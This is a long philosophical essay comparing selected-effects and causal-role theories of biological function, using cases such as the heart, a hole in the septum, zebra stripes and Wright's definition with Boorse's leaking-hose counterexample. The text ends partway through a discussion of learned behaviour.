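# Selected-effects and causal-role theories of biological function

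## What a theory of biological function is asked to explain

In biology, the function of a part or trait is what it is for, or what it contributes to a larger system. Biologists ascribe functions at every scale. The philosopher Justin Garson gives three examples in *Function and Teleology*: the function of the kidney is to remove waste from the blood, that of haemoglobin is to carry oxygen to the tissues, and that of myelin, the sheath around many nerve fibres, is to help nerve signals travel efficiently. Biologists also ascribe functions to behaviour. In 1986 the zoologist Tim Caro tested predictions about stotting, the high stiff-legged leaping of gazelles, and judged predator detection the strongest candidate for its function. Doctors use the same vocabulary when they say that the kidney malfunctions in glomerulonephritis (a swelling of its filters), or myelin in multiple sclerosis. Philosophers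 have argued since about 1960 over what makes such statements true, and especially over whether it is a trait's history or what the trait does now.

### The puzzle of backwards causation

Zebra stripes illustrate the difficulty. Darwin doubted that they were camouflage, since a striped animal is conspicuous on an open plain. Other biologists have proposed that stripes cool the animal or help to keep the herd together. Caro and colleagues argue that they deter biting flies, including tsetse flies, which carry the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. In *The Strangeness of Functions* (2019), Garson examines this dispute to work out what the disputants are trying to explain. Caro called one paper "The function of zebra stripes" and a later one "Why is the giant panda black and white?", and Garson reads both titles as expressing the same kind of question. Caro also gathered data on where tsetse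 flies used to live, which he would not have needed if he wanted to know only what stripes do today. On this reading, stating the function of the stripes means explaining why zebras have them.

But a cause comes before its effect. A zebra's stripes cannot deter flies until the zebra has them, so deterring flies cannot have produced the stripes. Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, add that the effect may never occur. Most bees never use their stings, yet the function of a bee's sting is fairly clear.

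Artefacts don't raise this difficulty. Someone wanted to crack nuts, thought of a device that would do it, and made a nutcracker. The thought of the effect came before the device, even though the effect itself came after. Aquinas and later William Paley applied this reasoning to organisms and concluded that God had designed them. Biology no longer explains organisms by a designer's intentions, and without a designer, talk of purposes can look suspect. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed the usual suspicions: that such talk assumes a special life-force, requires effects to come before their causes, conflicts with mechanistic explanation, or attributes minds to things that have none.

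Bigelow and Pargetter reject one possible response, eliminativism, which they describe as the view that there are no functions in nature, only effects that happen to interest somebody. On this view, the kidney has one function for the anatomist and another for the chef. They object that this makes it too easy for function statements to be true. Many people are interested in rainbows, but a physicist would call it plainly false that the function of mist is to make them, whereas nobody reacts that way to the statement that teeth are for pulping food.

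### Three demands

Philosophers who keep the notion of function in biology mostly want a theory of it to do three things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), these demands have become canonical in the debate, though they are not strict conditions of adequacy and not everybody accepts them.

The first task of a theory of function is to explain why a trait is there. An etiological theory takes this task literally and holds that an item's function depends on the history that explains why the item is there.

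A theory should also distinguish functions from effects that are useful by luck, so it cannot simply count every effect that helps the organism as a function. Noses hold up glasses, which benefits people who wear them, but that is not what noses are for. Similarly, the thump of a diseased heart can alert a doctor and so save the patient's life, but biologists do not count thumping among the heart's functions.

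Finally, a theory of function is asked to explain malfunction. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose cannot digest food, but digesting food is still its function, which is why its condition counts as a failure and not merely a change. An item's "proper function" is what it is supposed to do, and failing to do it counts as malfunction. Krohs, in the encyclopedia entry *Function*, points out that this makes biology look odd beside physics, which stopped measuring the parts of systems against a norm in the Renaissance. For Garson, calling functions "normative" means only that a thing can have a function it is unable to perform, and implies nothing about values or duties.

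When Garson asks biologists what functions are, many reply that a trait's function is just what it does. That answer fails the second demand, because traits also do many things that are not their functions, and the third, because the poisoned stomach is not performing its function. The answer would suit looser uses of the word, such as that of some anatomists, who contrast function with form and use it to mean every activity that a structure makes possible. The three demands apply to the narrower sense, in which the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound.

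Malfunction also depends on a distinction between a trait type, such as the human stomach, and its instances, such as the stomach of one overdose patient. What an instance can do depends on its present condition. On most accounts that allow malfunction, however, an instance gets its function from its type, so it can have a function it is unable to perform.

### What natural selection adds

Natural selection occurs in a population when individuals vary in some trait, offspring tend to inherit their parents' version of it, and the versions differ in fitness, meaning how well they equip their bearers to survive and reproduce. Fitter versions tend to become more common over the generations, or to remain common despite rivals, and nobody has to foresee or intend the result. If Caro is right about the flies, some ancestors of today's zebras had bolder stripes than others, those with bolder stripes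 were bitten less and so left more foals, and the foals tended to inherit the bolder stripes.

Once we distinguish types from instances, "zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies" no longer explains a thing by something that happened after it. Earlier instances of stripes deterred flies, and their success is part of the reason living zebras have stripes. Biologists made this connection well before philosophers worked it out. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz wrote in 1963 that a cat has sharp, curved claws to catch mice with, and meant only that the survival value of catching mice had bred cats with such claws. Garson names the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, writing in 1968, as perhaps the first to argue explicitly that such explanations are teleological, meaning that they account for a thing by an effect it tends to bring about.

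None of this settles whether function statements are about selection. William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, and the philosophers who began the modern debate looked to logic for an answer.

### Hempel and Nagel

Carl Hempel in 1959 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 tried to fit function statements into the deductive-nomological model of scientific explanation. In this model, explaining a fact means deducing it from general laws together with the particular circumstances. Hempel and Nagel hoped to deduce the presence of the trait that has the function.

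Hempel's example was the heartbeat, which has the function of circulating the blood. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the argument that Hempel considered. Applied to the heart, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A certain vertebrate is in proper working order.
2. It can be in proper working order only if its tissues receive nutriment and lose their waste.
3. If it had a beating heart, its tissues would receive nutriment and lose their waste.
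4. Therefore it has a beating heart.

The conclusion that a heart is present does not follow, since something else might do the same job. Hempel therefore concluded that a functional analysis gives no adequate grounds for expecting the item rather than one of its alternatives. The analysis may still feel like an explanation, partly because anyone who asks why the heart is there already knows that it is.

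Nagel made the argument valid by treating the trait as necessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* uses the heart as an example: every vertebrate with the appropriate organisation, in the appropriate environment, has circulating blood; without a heart it would not have circulating blood; so it must have a heart. The second premise is false, because surgeons have kept blood moving with artificial pumps. Nagel answered that the claim was about actual living systems, not logical possibilities, but patients with artificial pumps are actual living systems.

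A defender might restrict the premise to normal circumstances, which would exclude surgery. Cummins replies that the function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet even in normal circumstances the left kidney is not necessary for this, because there is a right one. The brain's duplicated mechanisms raise the same problem. The defender is left with either an invalid argument with true premises or a valid argument with a false premise.

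Even a flawless deduction would not have explained why a trait is present. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building is that tall. Similarly, photosynthesis in a plant is good evidence that chlorophyll is present, but it does not explain how the chlorophyll came to be there. Cummins seems right that Hempel and Nagel offered a pattern of inference where they needed to identify a cause.

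They did little better with the other two demands. Hempel distinguished circulation from heart sounds by saying that circulation secures something necessary for the organism's "proper working". Cummins objects that being in proper working order is just performing one's functions properly, which makes the analysis circular. Reading the phrase as "alive and healthy" instead faces counterexamples. In some species of salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the fish, yet those organs still have a function. Adrenalin helps overweight people lose harmful fat by speeding up their metabolism, but this is not its function. Both arguments also start from an organism in which things are going well, so it is hard to see how either could be used to explain malfunction, as when a heart has stopped.

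### Rejecting a demand

Cummins thought the first demand was the source of the trouble, and dropped it. He held that citing a function explains why a thing is there only when somebody put it there for a reason. The upright pointer of a sundial is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time. If the pointer turns out to be a slab that fell from a ruined ceiling, and villagers have merely been reading the time from it for centuries, it may still have that function, but the function doesn't explain why it is there. In Cummins's view, the functions of hearts and chlorophyll don't explain why they are there either, because nobody put them there for a reason.

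Cummins argued against the seemingly obvious answer that natural selection explains why an organism has a trait. His example is the contractile vacuole, a tiny chamber that single-celled freshwater organisms use to pump out excess water. Marine relatives have the vacuole too, although they face the reverse problem, and Cummins thinks the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. In his view, an organism has the vacuole because its inherited genetic plan specifies one. Success or failure in the struggle for life does not alter such plans, so selection can only "trim the set" of plans that mutation has produced.

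This is correct about the individual organism, but Cummins concedes that selection may explain why the sort of organism that has contractile vacuoles exists at all. That is very nearly what an etiological theorist wants to explain, since the etiological question is why the type is still around, not how one organism came to grow its own instance. Philosophers who ground functions in selection still disagree over whether selection only filters variations that arise independently of it, as Elliott Sober argues, or also helps produce them, as Karen Neander argues.

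Cummins and others also reject the third demand. A heart with a hole in its septum may fail to circulate enough blood to sustain life, and on Cummins's view it then lacks the function of doing so. Arno Wouters and Paul Davies deny that malfunction matters to the way biologists ascribe functions. Wouters suspects that philosophers imported the demand from the philosophy of mind, where many hope to explain false beliefs as a kind of malfunction. Davies has a sharper argument against selection theories in particular. If something is a heart because it has the selected capacity to pump, then an organ that cannot pump is not a heart, and so not a malfunctioning heart either. *Malfunction defended* (Sullivan-Bissett 2016) responds by classifying organs by structure as well as function, so that a heart that cannot pump still counts as a heart. That seems a fair answer, and giving up malfunction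 would be a serious loss in any case, since so much of medicine consists in finding out which part has failed to do what.

### The theories and the cases

This report refers to four theories throughout. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defends the selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. According to the causal-role theory, which descends from Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it. According to Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity theory, a trait's function is the effect that disposes the trait to raise its bearer's chances of survival or reproduction. Christopher Boorse developed the goal-contribution theory in the 1970s, and *Rethinking Functions*, a post on the Brains Blog, defends a recent form of it. On this theory, a trait's function is its regular contribution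 to the organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction.

All four theories give the same answer for the heart of a healthy animal, so harder cases are needed to separate them. The following sections apply each theory to ten cases, eight from biology and its thought experiments and two from machine learning, to determine whether the item has a function and, if so, which one. How much an awkward answer should count against a theory depends on what the theory is for. *Two dimensions of the biological function debate* (Chen 2024) distinguishes a descriptive project, in which biologists' usage is the final test, from a prescriptive one, in which a philosopher proposes an account despite that usage. An answer that no biologist would accept is nearly decisive against a descriptive theory, but a prescriptive theory can survive it if the proposed concept serves some purpose that the old one could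 not.

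## The heart: its causal role and what it was selected for

Everyone in the debate agrees that a healthy heart has the function of pumping blood. The theories differ over what makes this true, and the difference matters when a heart is defective or when somebody finds a use for the sound it makes.

### Analysing the circulation

Cummins begins with dispositions, such as sugar's solubility. Sugar would dissolve in water and many things would not, so something about sugar must explain this. Sometimes a general law is enough. Archimedes' principle, which applies to every submerged object, explains why an object that weighs less than the water it displaces will rise when released under water. In other cases we explain a capacity by breaking it up into simpler ones. An assembly line can turn out a finished product because each worker can do one limited task and the tasks follow a certain order.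 A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain what the whole line can do.

Cummins thinks that talk of functions belongs to explanations of this analytical kind, and he builds that into his definition. Where x is part of a system s, x has the function of F-ing in s, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of s to G, just in case:

1. x is capable of F-ing in s; and
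2. A gives an appropriate and adequate account of how s is able to G, partly by appealing to x's capacity to F in s.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, applies the analysis to the heart, with s as the circulatory system and G as delivering oxygen and calories to the tissues. The analysis lists what the parts can do: the heart pumps blood, the arteries carry it, the kidneys filter it, and valves in the veins keep it moving in one direction. Together, and in the right arrangement, these capacities make up the system's capacity to supply the tissues. Pumping is the heart's function relative to this analysis because the heart can pump and the analysis would fail without its pumping.

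We can repeat the procedure one level down, with the heart as the system and pumping as the capacity to explain. The chambers alternately receive and expel blood, the heart's valves stop it from flowing back, and the contraction of the muscle supplies the force. Relative to this analysis, the function of a heart valve is to prevent backflow. Muscle contraction can be analyzed in turn, and Cummins expects biologists to continue until the remaining capacities are simple enough for general laws to explain them.

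Cummins says little about how the parts must fit together, requiring only an organisation that a flow chart could represent. Craver adds that the heart has to sit between particular veins and arteries, and its size has to suit theirs. Timing matters too, since blood from the body must pass through the lungs before the heart sends it out again. Craver also finds Cummins's account ambiguous about whether the heart's function is what it does alone or what this contributes in context. We can describe the heart as contracting, expelling blood, pumping blood around the body or distributing oxygen. It can contract by itself, but it cannot distribute oxygen without blood, vessels and a supply of oxygen. Craver holds that a complete description of the heart's role includes both what it does alone and what this contributes.

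Cummins deliberately leaves survival and reproduction out of his definition. Suppose pigeons had no serious predators, plenty of food and no need to migrate, so that flying merely wasted their energy. He thinks we would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly. Flight is a complicated capacity that needs an anatomical explanation, whether or not it benefits pigeons.

### What ancestral hearts did

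Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, looks instead to where an item came from. Her definition has two branches, and she describes satisfying one of them as necessary, and close to sufficient, for having a proper function. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if either of these is true:

1. It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the properties it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
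2. It is the product of a device that itself has the function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing items of this sort.

Millikan wants the definition to cover customs, words and tools as well as organs. The first branch applies to the heart. Hearts do not literally copy other hearts, so she describes an organ's proper function in terms of genes. It is roughly something the organ's ancestors did that helped to spread the genes responsible for the organ, and so helps to explain why the organ exists.

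Neander gives a narrower definition for physiology, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. On her account, an item's proper function is to do whatever items of its type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype, or inherited genetic make-up, that produces the item. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, either through its own offspring or through relatives.

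The heart's pumping meets both definitions. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which supplied the tissues and kept animals alive long enough to breed. Animals whose genes gave them hearts that pumped better left more descendants, and today's hearts grow from the genes that spread or persisted in this way. By the same reasoning, the valves have the function of preventing backflow, so the selected-effects theory and Cummins's theory agree so far.

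Ancestral hearts also thumped, and ours thump because they resemble those hearts. But as far as anyone knows, thumping did not help those ancestors reproduce. Animals with silent hearts that pumped equally well would presumably have left just as many descendants. So there was selection of hearts that thump, but no selection for thumping. Doctors do save lives by listening to hearts, but this practice began far too recently to explain why vertebrates have hearts.

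Cummins mentions a suggestion that heart sounds have a psychological function. A selected-effects theorist could agree only if ancestors whose hearts made an audible sound had survived or reproduced more because of it. Evidence that the sound affects people today would not be enough.

Both theories pick out pumping as the heart's function, but the causal-role theory uses it to help explain how the body supplies its tissues, while the selected-effects theory uses it to help explain why hearts exist. Cummins denied that a function could help explain why something is present unless someone had put it there deliberately. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues, against Cummins, that the functions of structures can be part of the causal explanation of their presence even in evolved organisms.

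Millikan calls Cummins's analysis highly illuminating. She thinks he has defined what it is to function *as* something, whereas she is defining what it is to have a function in the sense of a purpose. Clouds, for example, function as producers of rain in the water cycle but have no purpose. If she is right, the two theories are partly about different things. They still conflict over whether a failing organ has kept its function.

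### A hole in the septum

The septum is the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. The right side pumps blood to the lungs, and the left side pumps the blood that returns from them to the rest of the body. If the septum has a hole, blood leaks from one side to the other, and the heart may be unable to circulate enough blood to sustain life.

On the selected-effects theory, this is a malfunction. Ancestral septa kept the two streams of blood apart, which helped spread the genes for septa, so keeping the streams apart is this septum's function too. Likewise, the heart as a whole still has the function of pumping blood, however badly it does so. Garson sees nothing puzzling about a trait having a function it cannot perform, because the function depends on the trait's history, while the ability to perform it depends on the trait's present condition.

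Cummins's first condition requires a part to be capable of performing its function, so a heart with a hole in it cannot have a function that it is unable to perform. If we analyse the capacity to circulate enough blood to keep the animal alive, the leaking heart lacks that function, because the animal does not have the capacity and its heart cannot contribute to it as a healthy heart does. If we analyse the lesser capacity to move some blood around the body, the heart can contribute, so it has that function and performs it. We could also analyse how the defect makes the animal breathless, and the hole would then have a causal role.

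Cummins allows that we may properly say a device has the function of preventing accidents, even if it cannot prevent them, when we have its designer's intentions in mind. He sets such cases aside because he thinks intentions play no part in scientists' functional analyses of brains and organisms.

A defender of the causal-role theory might try to account for malfunction by comparing the heart with others. Hearts typically pump enough blood and this one does not, so it is defective. Millikan objects that this does not explain how an item that cannot do the job came to belong to the same category as those that can. Resemblance is not enough, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. It is also unnecessary, since a can opener designed on an entirely new principle would still be a can opener even if it didn't work. Comparing an item with what is typical also gives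 the wrong result wherever failure is common. A mating display is for attracting a mate, even though a typical display may well fail to attract one.

Davies uses Millikan's question against the selected-effects theory she defends, arguing that an organ unable to pump is not a heart at all. Natural selection favours some variants of a trait over others. It favoured a particular wing colour in the peppered moth, not wing colouring in general, and it likewise favoured hearts that could pump. If "heart" means the same thing throughout the selected-effects definition, the present-day hearts that inherit the function must also be able to pump. The theorist could widen the type to include every variant, but then moths with the unsuccessful colour would inherit the function for which selection favoured the successful colour.

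Sullivan-Bissett first narrows Davies's objection. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed did have the capacity that selection favoured, and Davies gives no argument that a heart must keep that capacity to stay in the type. This answers the objection for injuries and for diseases that develop later in life, but not for defects present from birth, which include many cases of a hole in the septum.

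For those, she proposes a type that is wider than "hearts that can pump" and narrower than "hearts of every sort". To belong to it, an organ must have one of a set of structural properties, and it must descend in the right way from an organ that also had one of them, could pump, and was selected for pumping. She suggests that one way to specify the structural properties is by how the organ developed. The activity of the genes that built it must fall within a range that we could call, metaphorically, a reasonable attempt at building a heart.

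Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000 and results from mutations in a single gene, TBX5. Most of these mutations prevent the body from making a protein that switches on other genes needed for the arms and heart to develop normally, and a common result is a hole in the septum. Because only one gene is mutated and the organ is still close to an ordinary heart, Sullivan-Bissett counts it as a malfunctioning heart, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue in the same place would not be a heart.

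Neander and Alex Rosenberg assign traits to types in another way. They trace the line of inheritance from ancestral traits to present ones and divide it wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. A trait has the function of producing that effect only if it belongs to a segment in which there was selection for the effect. A heart with a leaking septum belongs to the same segment as its healthy relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this method in connection with a related charge, that the theory is circular.

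Both proposals avoid Davies's dilemma, because neither requires a heart to resemble its successful ancestors in the respect that made them successful. Sullivan-Bissett admits that her phrase "reasonable attempt" is vague, but that seems tolerable, since embryos themselves produce borderline organs. A more serious problem concerns Millikan's view that a heart is a heart by reference to its function. If structure and descent also have to decide what counts as a heart, function is no longer the only criterion.

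Davies also doubts that a history of success could set a standard for anything living now. But selected-effects theorists who use "normative" in Garson's modest sense claim only that malfunction is possible. That answers Davies, as long as no one later uses "supposed to" to claim more than this.

### Are causal roles too cheap?

The usual objection to Cummins's theory is that it attributes functions to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so it seems to have a function. By the same reasoning, heart sounds might have the function of helping doctors diagnose disease, and parts of a tumour might have the function of helping it grow.

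Cummins raises the problem himself with a deliberately silly analysis. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise". The heart produces the throb, and the noise can vary in tempo because the heart can beat at different rates. All of this is presumably true, but it does little to support the claim that the heart's function is to throb.

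His answer is that some analyses explain much more than others. An analysis is more interesting:

- the less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain;
- the more they differ from it in type; and
- the more complex the organisation needed to get from one to the other.

The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on all three counts, since it explains a noise by smaller noises that merely occur together. Explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros does well, because the explanation depends almost entirely on how the machine is organised. Cummins accepts that this is a matter of degree, and that talk of functions makes less sense as organisation becomes less important. He calls this philosophically disappointing but thinks it unavoidable.

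These limits exclude an analysis of noise-making for its own sake, but not an analysis of diagnosis. A patient, a stethoscope and a trained doctor together form a system that can detect a faulty valve. Making a thump is far less sophisticated than detecting a faulty valve, and quite different in type, and it takes a good deal of organisation to get from one to the other. Relative to an analysis of that system, producing sound is a function of the heart. Cummins can accept this. He thinks "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong only because we normally have circulation in mind, and that it would not sound odd in an analysis that made use of the noise. But he cannot give a reason to call pumping the heart's real function and the thump a lucky side effect.

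Craver accepts the same consequence and makes it part of his view. He regards Cummins's three limits as symptoms of a good analysis and looks for what lies behind them. He uses the contrasting example of a glass of gin, whose volume stays the same however we stir it or exchange one portion for another. A heart and a kidney, however, cannot change places without stopping the circulation. On his account, parts have roles in a mechanism when what the whole does depends in this way on how, where and when they act on one another.

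That organisation is a fact about the body, but the choice of which activity to explain depends on what somebody wants to understand, build, control or predict, and the activity need not benefit the organism. Heart sounds are irrelevant to circulation, though they may be relevant to a diagnostic mechanism. The parts of the mechanisms behind high blood pressure and hardening of the arteries have roles too. The view that a part's function depends partly on the investigator's perspective is called perspectivalism.

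We use functions to decide what belongs to a mechanism and where one mechanism ends and another begins. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on a perspective, so do the levels into which mechanisms fall, and that Craver therefore cannot treat the levels as real while treating functions as perspectival. The argument threatens his picture of nature more than his account of the heart, because a doctor and a physiologist can still agree on every causal fact about the heart's thumping while giving it a role in different explanations.

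The tumour example is weaker than it looks, because cancer researchers do ascribe functions to parts of tumours. Goldwasser (2023), in *Finding Normality in Abnormality*, examines a 2012 melanoma study by Héctor Peinado and colleagues. Melanomas release small membrane-bound vesicles, some of which carry a signalling protein called Met through the blood to the bone marrow. There the protein mobilises immature cells, which inflame distant organs, make their blood vessels leak and help new vessels to grow. This prepares those organs for secondary tumours.

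Peinado and colleagues compared patients at early and late stages of melanoma. They also engineered mouse melanomas to produce vesicles without Met, fewer vesicles or no vesicles, and found that the tumours grew and spread less. They described their work as exploring the function of these vesicles. So giving functions to parts of a tumour doesn't count against a theory that aims to describe how biologists talk.

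Goldwasser thinks these functions are more than causal roles. In his view, the vesicles are, in a minimal sense, supposed to deliver Met, since the researchers speak of *the* function of melanoma vesicles and include those that carry no Met. He denies that such a standard must come from health. If an Olympic sprinter's leg muscles waste away, they may become less healthy while coming closer to what is normal for human beings.

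He also counts tumours as evidence against the selected-effects theory. Some parts of tumours spread by chance, or because they were linked to something else that selection favoured, so their functions cannot come from selection for their effects. How far selection operates among tumour cells is disputed, however, and where it does operate, a selected-effects theorist can recognise functions that serve the tumour at the patient's expense.

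The study supports causal roles better than it supports standards. To interpret their results in mice, Peinado and colleagues had to know what Met-carrying vesicles do and what happens without them, but they did not have to assume that a vesicle without Met had failed at anything. Goldwasser replies that identifying a standard helps researchers find something that treatment can disrupt, but knowing the causal role seems to help just as much.

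### Harvey before Darwin

In 1616, William Harvey stated that the heart's chief function was to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities of the body, a statement the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as an example of a teleological claim. Harvey knew nothing of natural selection, and Larry Wright, Boorse and Nagel have all used this against theories that define function by selection. They argue that if he could still know the heart's function, "function" cannot mean an effect for which selection favoured a trait.

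The causal-role theory has no such difficulty. Craver describes Harvey's later book on the movement of the heart and blood as setting out how the parts of the circulation are arranged and in what order they act. This is close to what Cummins means by functional analysis.

Millikan replies that the objection misunderstands the kind of definition she is offering. A descriptive definition states what people go by when they apply a word. A theoretical definition states what the thing is, as when a chemist defines water as H₂O. Doctors diagnosed consumption long before anyone knew that most cases were tuberculosis, a bacterial infection. Similarly, Harvey could recognise the heart's function from what the heart does and how well it is built for doing it. Millikan thinks these present features are reliable signs of the heart's function but do not give it that function, just as turning litmus paper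 red is a reliable sign of an acid but does not make something an acid.

This answers the objection, but only if there is a single kind of thing behind the signs. Millikan uses jade, which turned out to be two chemically distinct minerals, to show how that assumption can fail. She claims that functions are not like jade, and that the organs, tools, words and customs to which we ordinarily ascribe functions all have proper functions. This empirical claim could be false. If many of biology's function statements are about causal roles, as function pluralists believe, then her definition covers only one of two kinds of function. She says the ultimate defence of such a definition is its usefulness in building theories.

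Neander keeps conceptual analysis, which she thinks has an important role in the philosophy of science, but asks whose concept is being analyzed. Her definition draws on the functions that biologists ascribe and uses their background theory, which now includes natural selection, to make the notion more precise. On this approach, what Harvey had in mind does not test the definition, just as what Aristotle meant by "element" does not test a definition for modern chemists.

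But Neander's theory has to fit how biologists use the word "function", and their usage varies. Goldwasser points to systematists, who classify organisms by descent. They may say that a crocodile's tail has the function of propelling it through water because they want to record that an ancestor used its tail in the same way. Here "function" refers to what the tail does or did, without implying that the tail is supposed to do anything. Neander's definition does not fit this use, which she and Garson both distinguish from the proper functions they want to define.

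Garson follows Millikan, but he thinks the definition should be more than theoretically useful. It should also preserve the central features of biological usage, including the possibility of malfunction, and fit reasonably well with clear judgements about particular cases, such as that hearts and wings have functions but the parts of rocks, hurricanes and candle flames do not.

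## A leaking gas hose: Wright's analysis and its counterexamples

The selected-effects theory grew out of a shorter proposal that did not mention natural selection. In his 1973 article "Functions", the philosopher Larry Wright held that when we say the function of X is Z, we mean that:

(a) X is there because it does Z; and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart, so pumping is the heart's function. Thumping also results from having a heart, but hearts are not there because they thump, so clause (a) excludes it. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines readily with haemoglobin, yet Wright thought it absurd to call this the oxygen's function. Clause (b) excludes it because combining with haemoglobin is how oxygen comes to be in the blood, not a result of its being there. Supplying energy is a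 result of the oxygen's being there, and it is also why the oxygen is there.

### What Wright gained

Philosophers in the 1960s were used to definitions of function "at least six lines long and four variables deep", as Godfrey-Smith (1993) remarks in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*. He thinks Wright could be so brief partly because ideas about explanation had changed. Hempel and Nagel had wanted explanations to be deductions. On Wright's more liberal view, an explanation only has to cite something that rules out some of the alternatives or makes them less likely, and which alternatives matter depends on the context. Pumping can therefore help explain why animals have hearts, even though other things, such as artificial pumps, also pump.

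Wright also distinguished functions from lucky benefits. A thing may be useful in many ways, but a use is a function only if the thing is there because of it. Godfrey-Smith points out that a theory of function with this requirement no longer needs to mention goals.

The definition doesn't specify how Z explains X's presence, so it covers both organs and artefacts. A nutcracker is in the drawer because it cracks nuts, and hearts are there because they pump blood, though only the nutcracker had a maker who intended the effect. For Wright, the deliberate placing that Cummins required is only one way an effect can explain why something is there.

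Artefacts that never work fit the definition less well. Wright held that a button on his dashboard has the function of activating the windscreen washer, even if it left the factory defective and nobody ever repairs it. Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, agrees and gives the example of Snowball, a deaf white cat whose ears still have the function of hearing. But activating the washer is not a consequence of a defective button's being there. To keep his verdict, Wright has to mean that buttons of this type activate washers, or that the manufacturer expected this one to, but his two clauses mention neither types nor expectations.

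### The leak

Wright meant his definition to be broad, and critics attacked it for its breadth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Grim published counterexamples in 1974, but the best known come from Boorse's reply, *Wright on functions* (1976). In one, a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Any scientist who tries to seal the leak breathes the gas and falls unconscious, so the leak stays open.

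Clause (a) requires that the leak be there because it knocks scientists out. Decaying rubber may explain why the leak began, but the leak is still there because the gas knocks out every scientist who comes to fix it. Clause (b) requires that scientists be knocked out as a consequence of the leak's being there, and they are. So by Wright's definition, the function of the leak is to knock out scientists, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. Nor would anyone say that the leak had malfunctioned if it gave off too little gas to stop a repair.

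If "X is there because it does Z" refers only to how X began, clause (a) excludes the leak, but it also excludes hearts. Mutations arise whether or not their effects will be useful, and selection explains why some of the resulting traits spread or survive. If clause (a) also covers why X has lasted, it includes hearts but seems to admit the leak too. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, observes that Wright's wording covers two processes. A type of trait can multiply over the generations because of what its instances do, and a single item can keep itself in existence. A person's heart also keeps itself in existence, because if it had stopped pumping last week, the person would have died and the heart with them.

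Boorse's other examples also involve single items that help keep themselves in existence. A man's obesity makes him sedentary, which keeps him obese. His obesity is there partly because it keeps him from exercising, but keeping him from exercising is not its function. Godfrey-Smith adapts the idea to a simpler object, a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream. Without the weight of the large rock, the current would wash the small one away. The small rock is there because it holds up the large one, so by Wright's definition, holding up the large rock is its function.

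### Ways to exclude it

One response keeps Wright's clauses and adds that the effect must do some good. Wright himself suggested something similar in 2013, when he proposed limiting functions to traits with a "virtue etiology". Peter McLaughlin had already proposed that an item's activity must benefit the system it belongs to. Adding a benefit requirement gives the right answer in all three cases, because nothing is good or bad for a hose or a rock, and the man's obesity harms him. Garson objects that McLaughlin never explains what it is for a system to have a good. He suspects that any explanation would bring in values, which most philosophers who want a naturalistic theory of function hope to avoid.

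Other philosophers have tried to distinguish organisms from leaky hoses by how they are organised. Gerhard Schlosser holds that an item that keeps itself going has a function only if it can do so in different ways in different circumstances. The brain mechanism behind the mimic octopus's disguises can make the animal resemble a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake, whereas a leak can only give off gas. Matteo Mossio and colleagues attribute functions only within a self-maintaining system whose parts contribute in different ways to maintaining the whole.

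Garson argues that panic disorder meets both conditions. Someone who has had a panic attack often becomes watchful for odd bodily sensations, and then mistakes a harmless one for the start of a heart attack, which brings on more panic. They may also avoid whatever set off the first attack, such as a yoga posture, and so never learn that it was safe. The disorder perpetuates itself in several ways, and its parts do different things. Yet doctors do not think that panic attacks have the function of making people watchful. An organisational theorist could reply that parts of tumours have functions even though they harm the patient, so parts of panic disorder might too. Garson accepts this about tumours, and says he can imagine evidence that would persuade him about panic disorder. He denies only that a thing has a function just because it perpetuates itself, however intricately it does so.

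Most etiological theorists instead restrict the kind of history that counts. Karen Neander in 1983 and Ruth Millikan in 1984 independently concluded that the history must involve selection. Millikan also required a lineage of copies. Under these restrictions, the leak has no function because it is not descended from earlier leaks that spread by knocking people out. The small rock has no function either, because it has no ancestors. Obesity may run in families, but it was not selected for making people sedentary.

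### What the restriction costs

The restriction removes some of the generality that made Wright's definition attractive. A newly invented gadget may have a clear function but, as *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out, it has no ancestors that were favoured for doing its job. An etiological theorist can appeal to the inventor's intentions, but must then explain why both intentions and selection produce functions.

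Learned behaviour is a more serious loss. Godfrey-Smith discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske, who studied how an animal's brain state comes to stand for something in the world. Suppose a brain state tends to occur when food is near, and through learning it comes to control the animal's approach because it indicates food. On Dretske's view, it now has the function of indicating food. This fits Wright's definition well, since the state controls movement because of what it indicates. But it may be the first state of its kind to play this role, so it need not belong to a lineage whose earlier members did the same.

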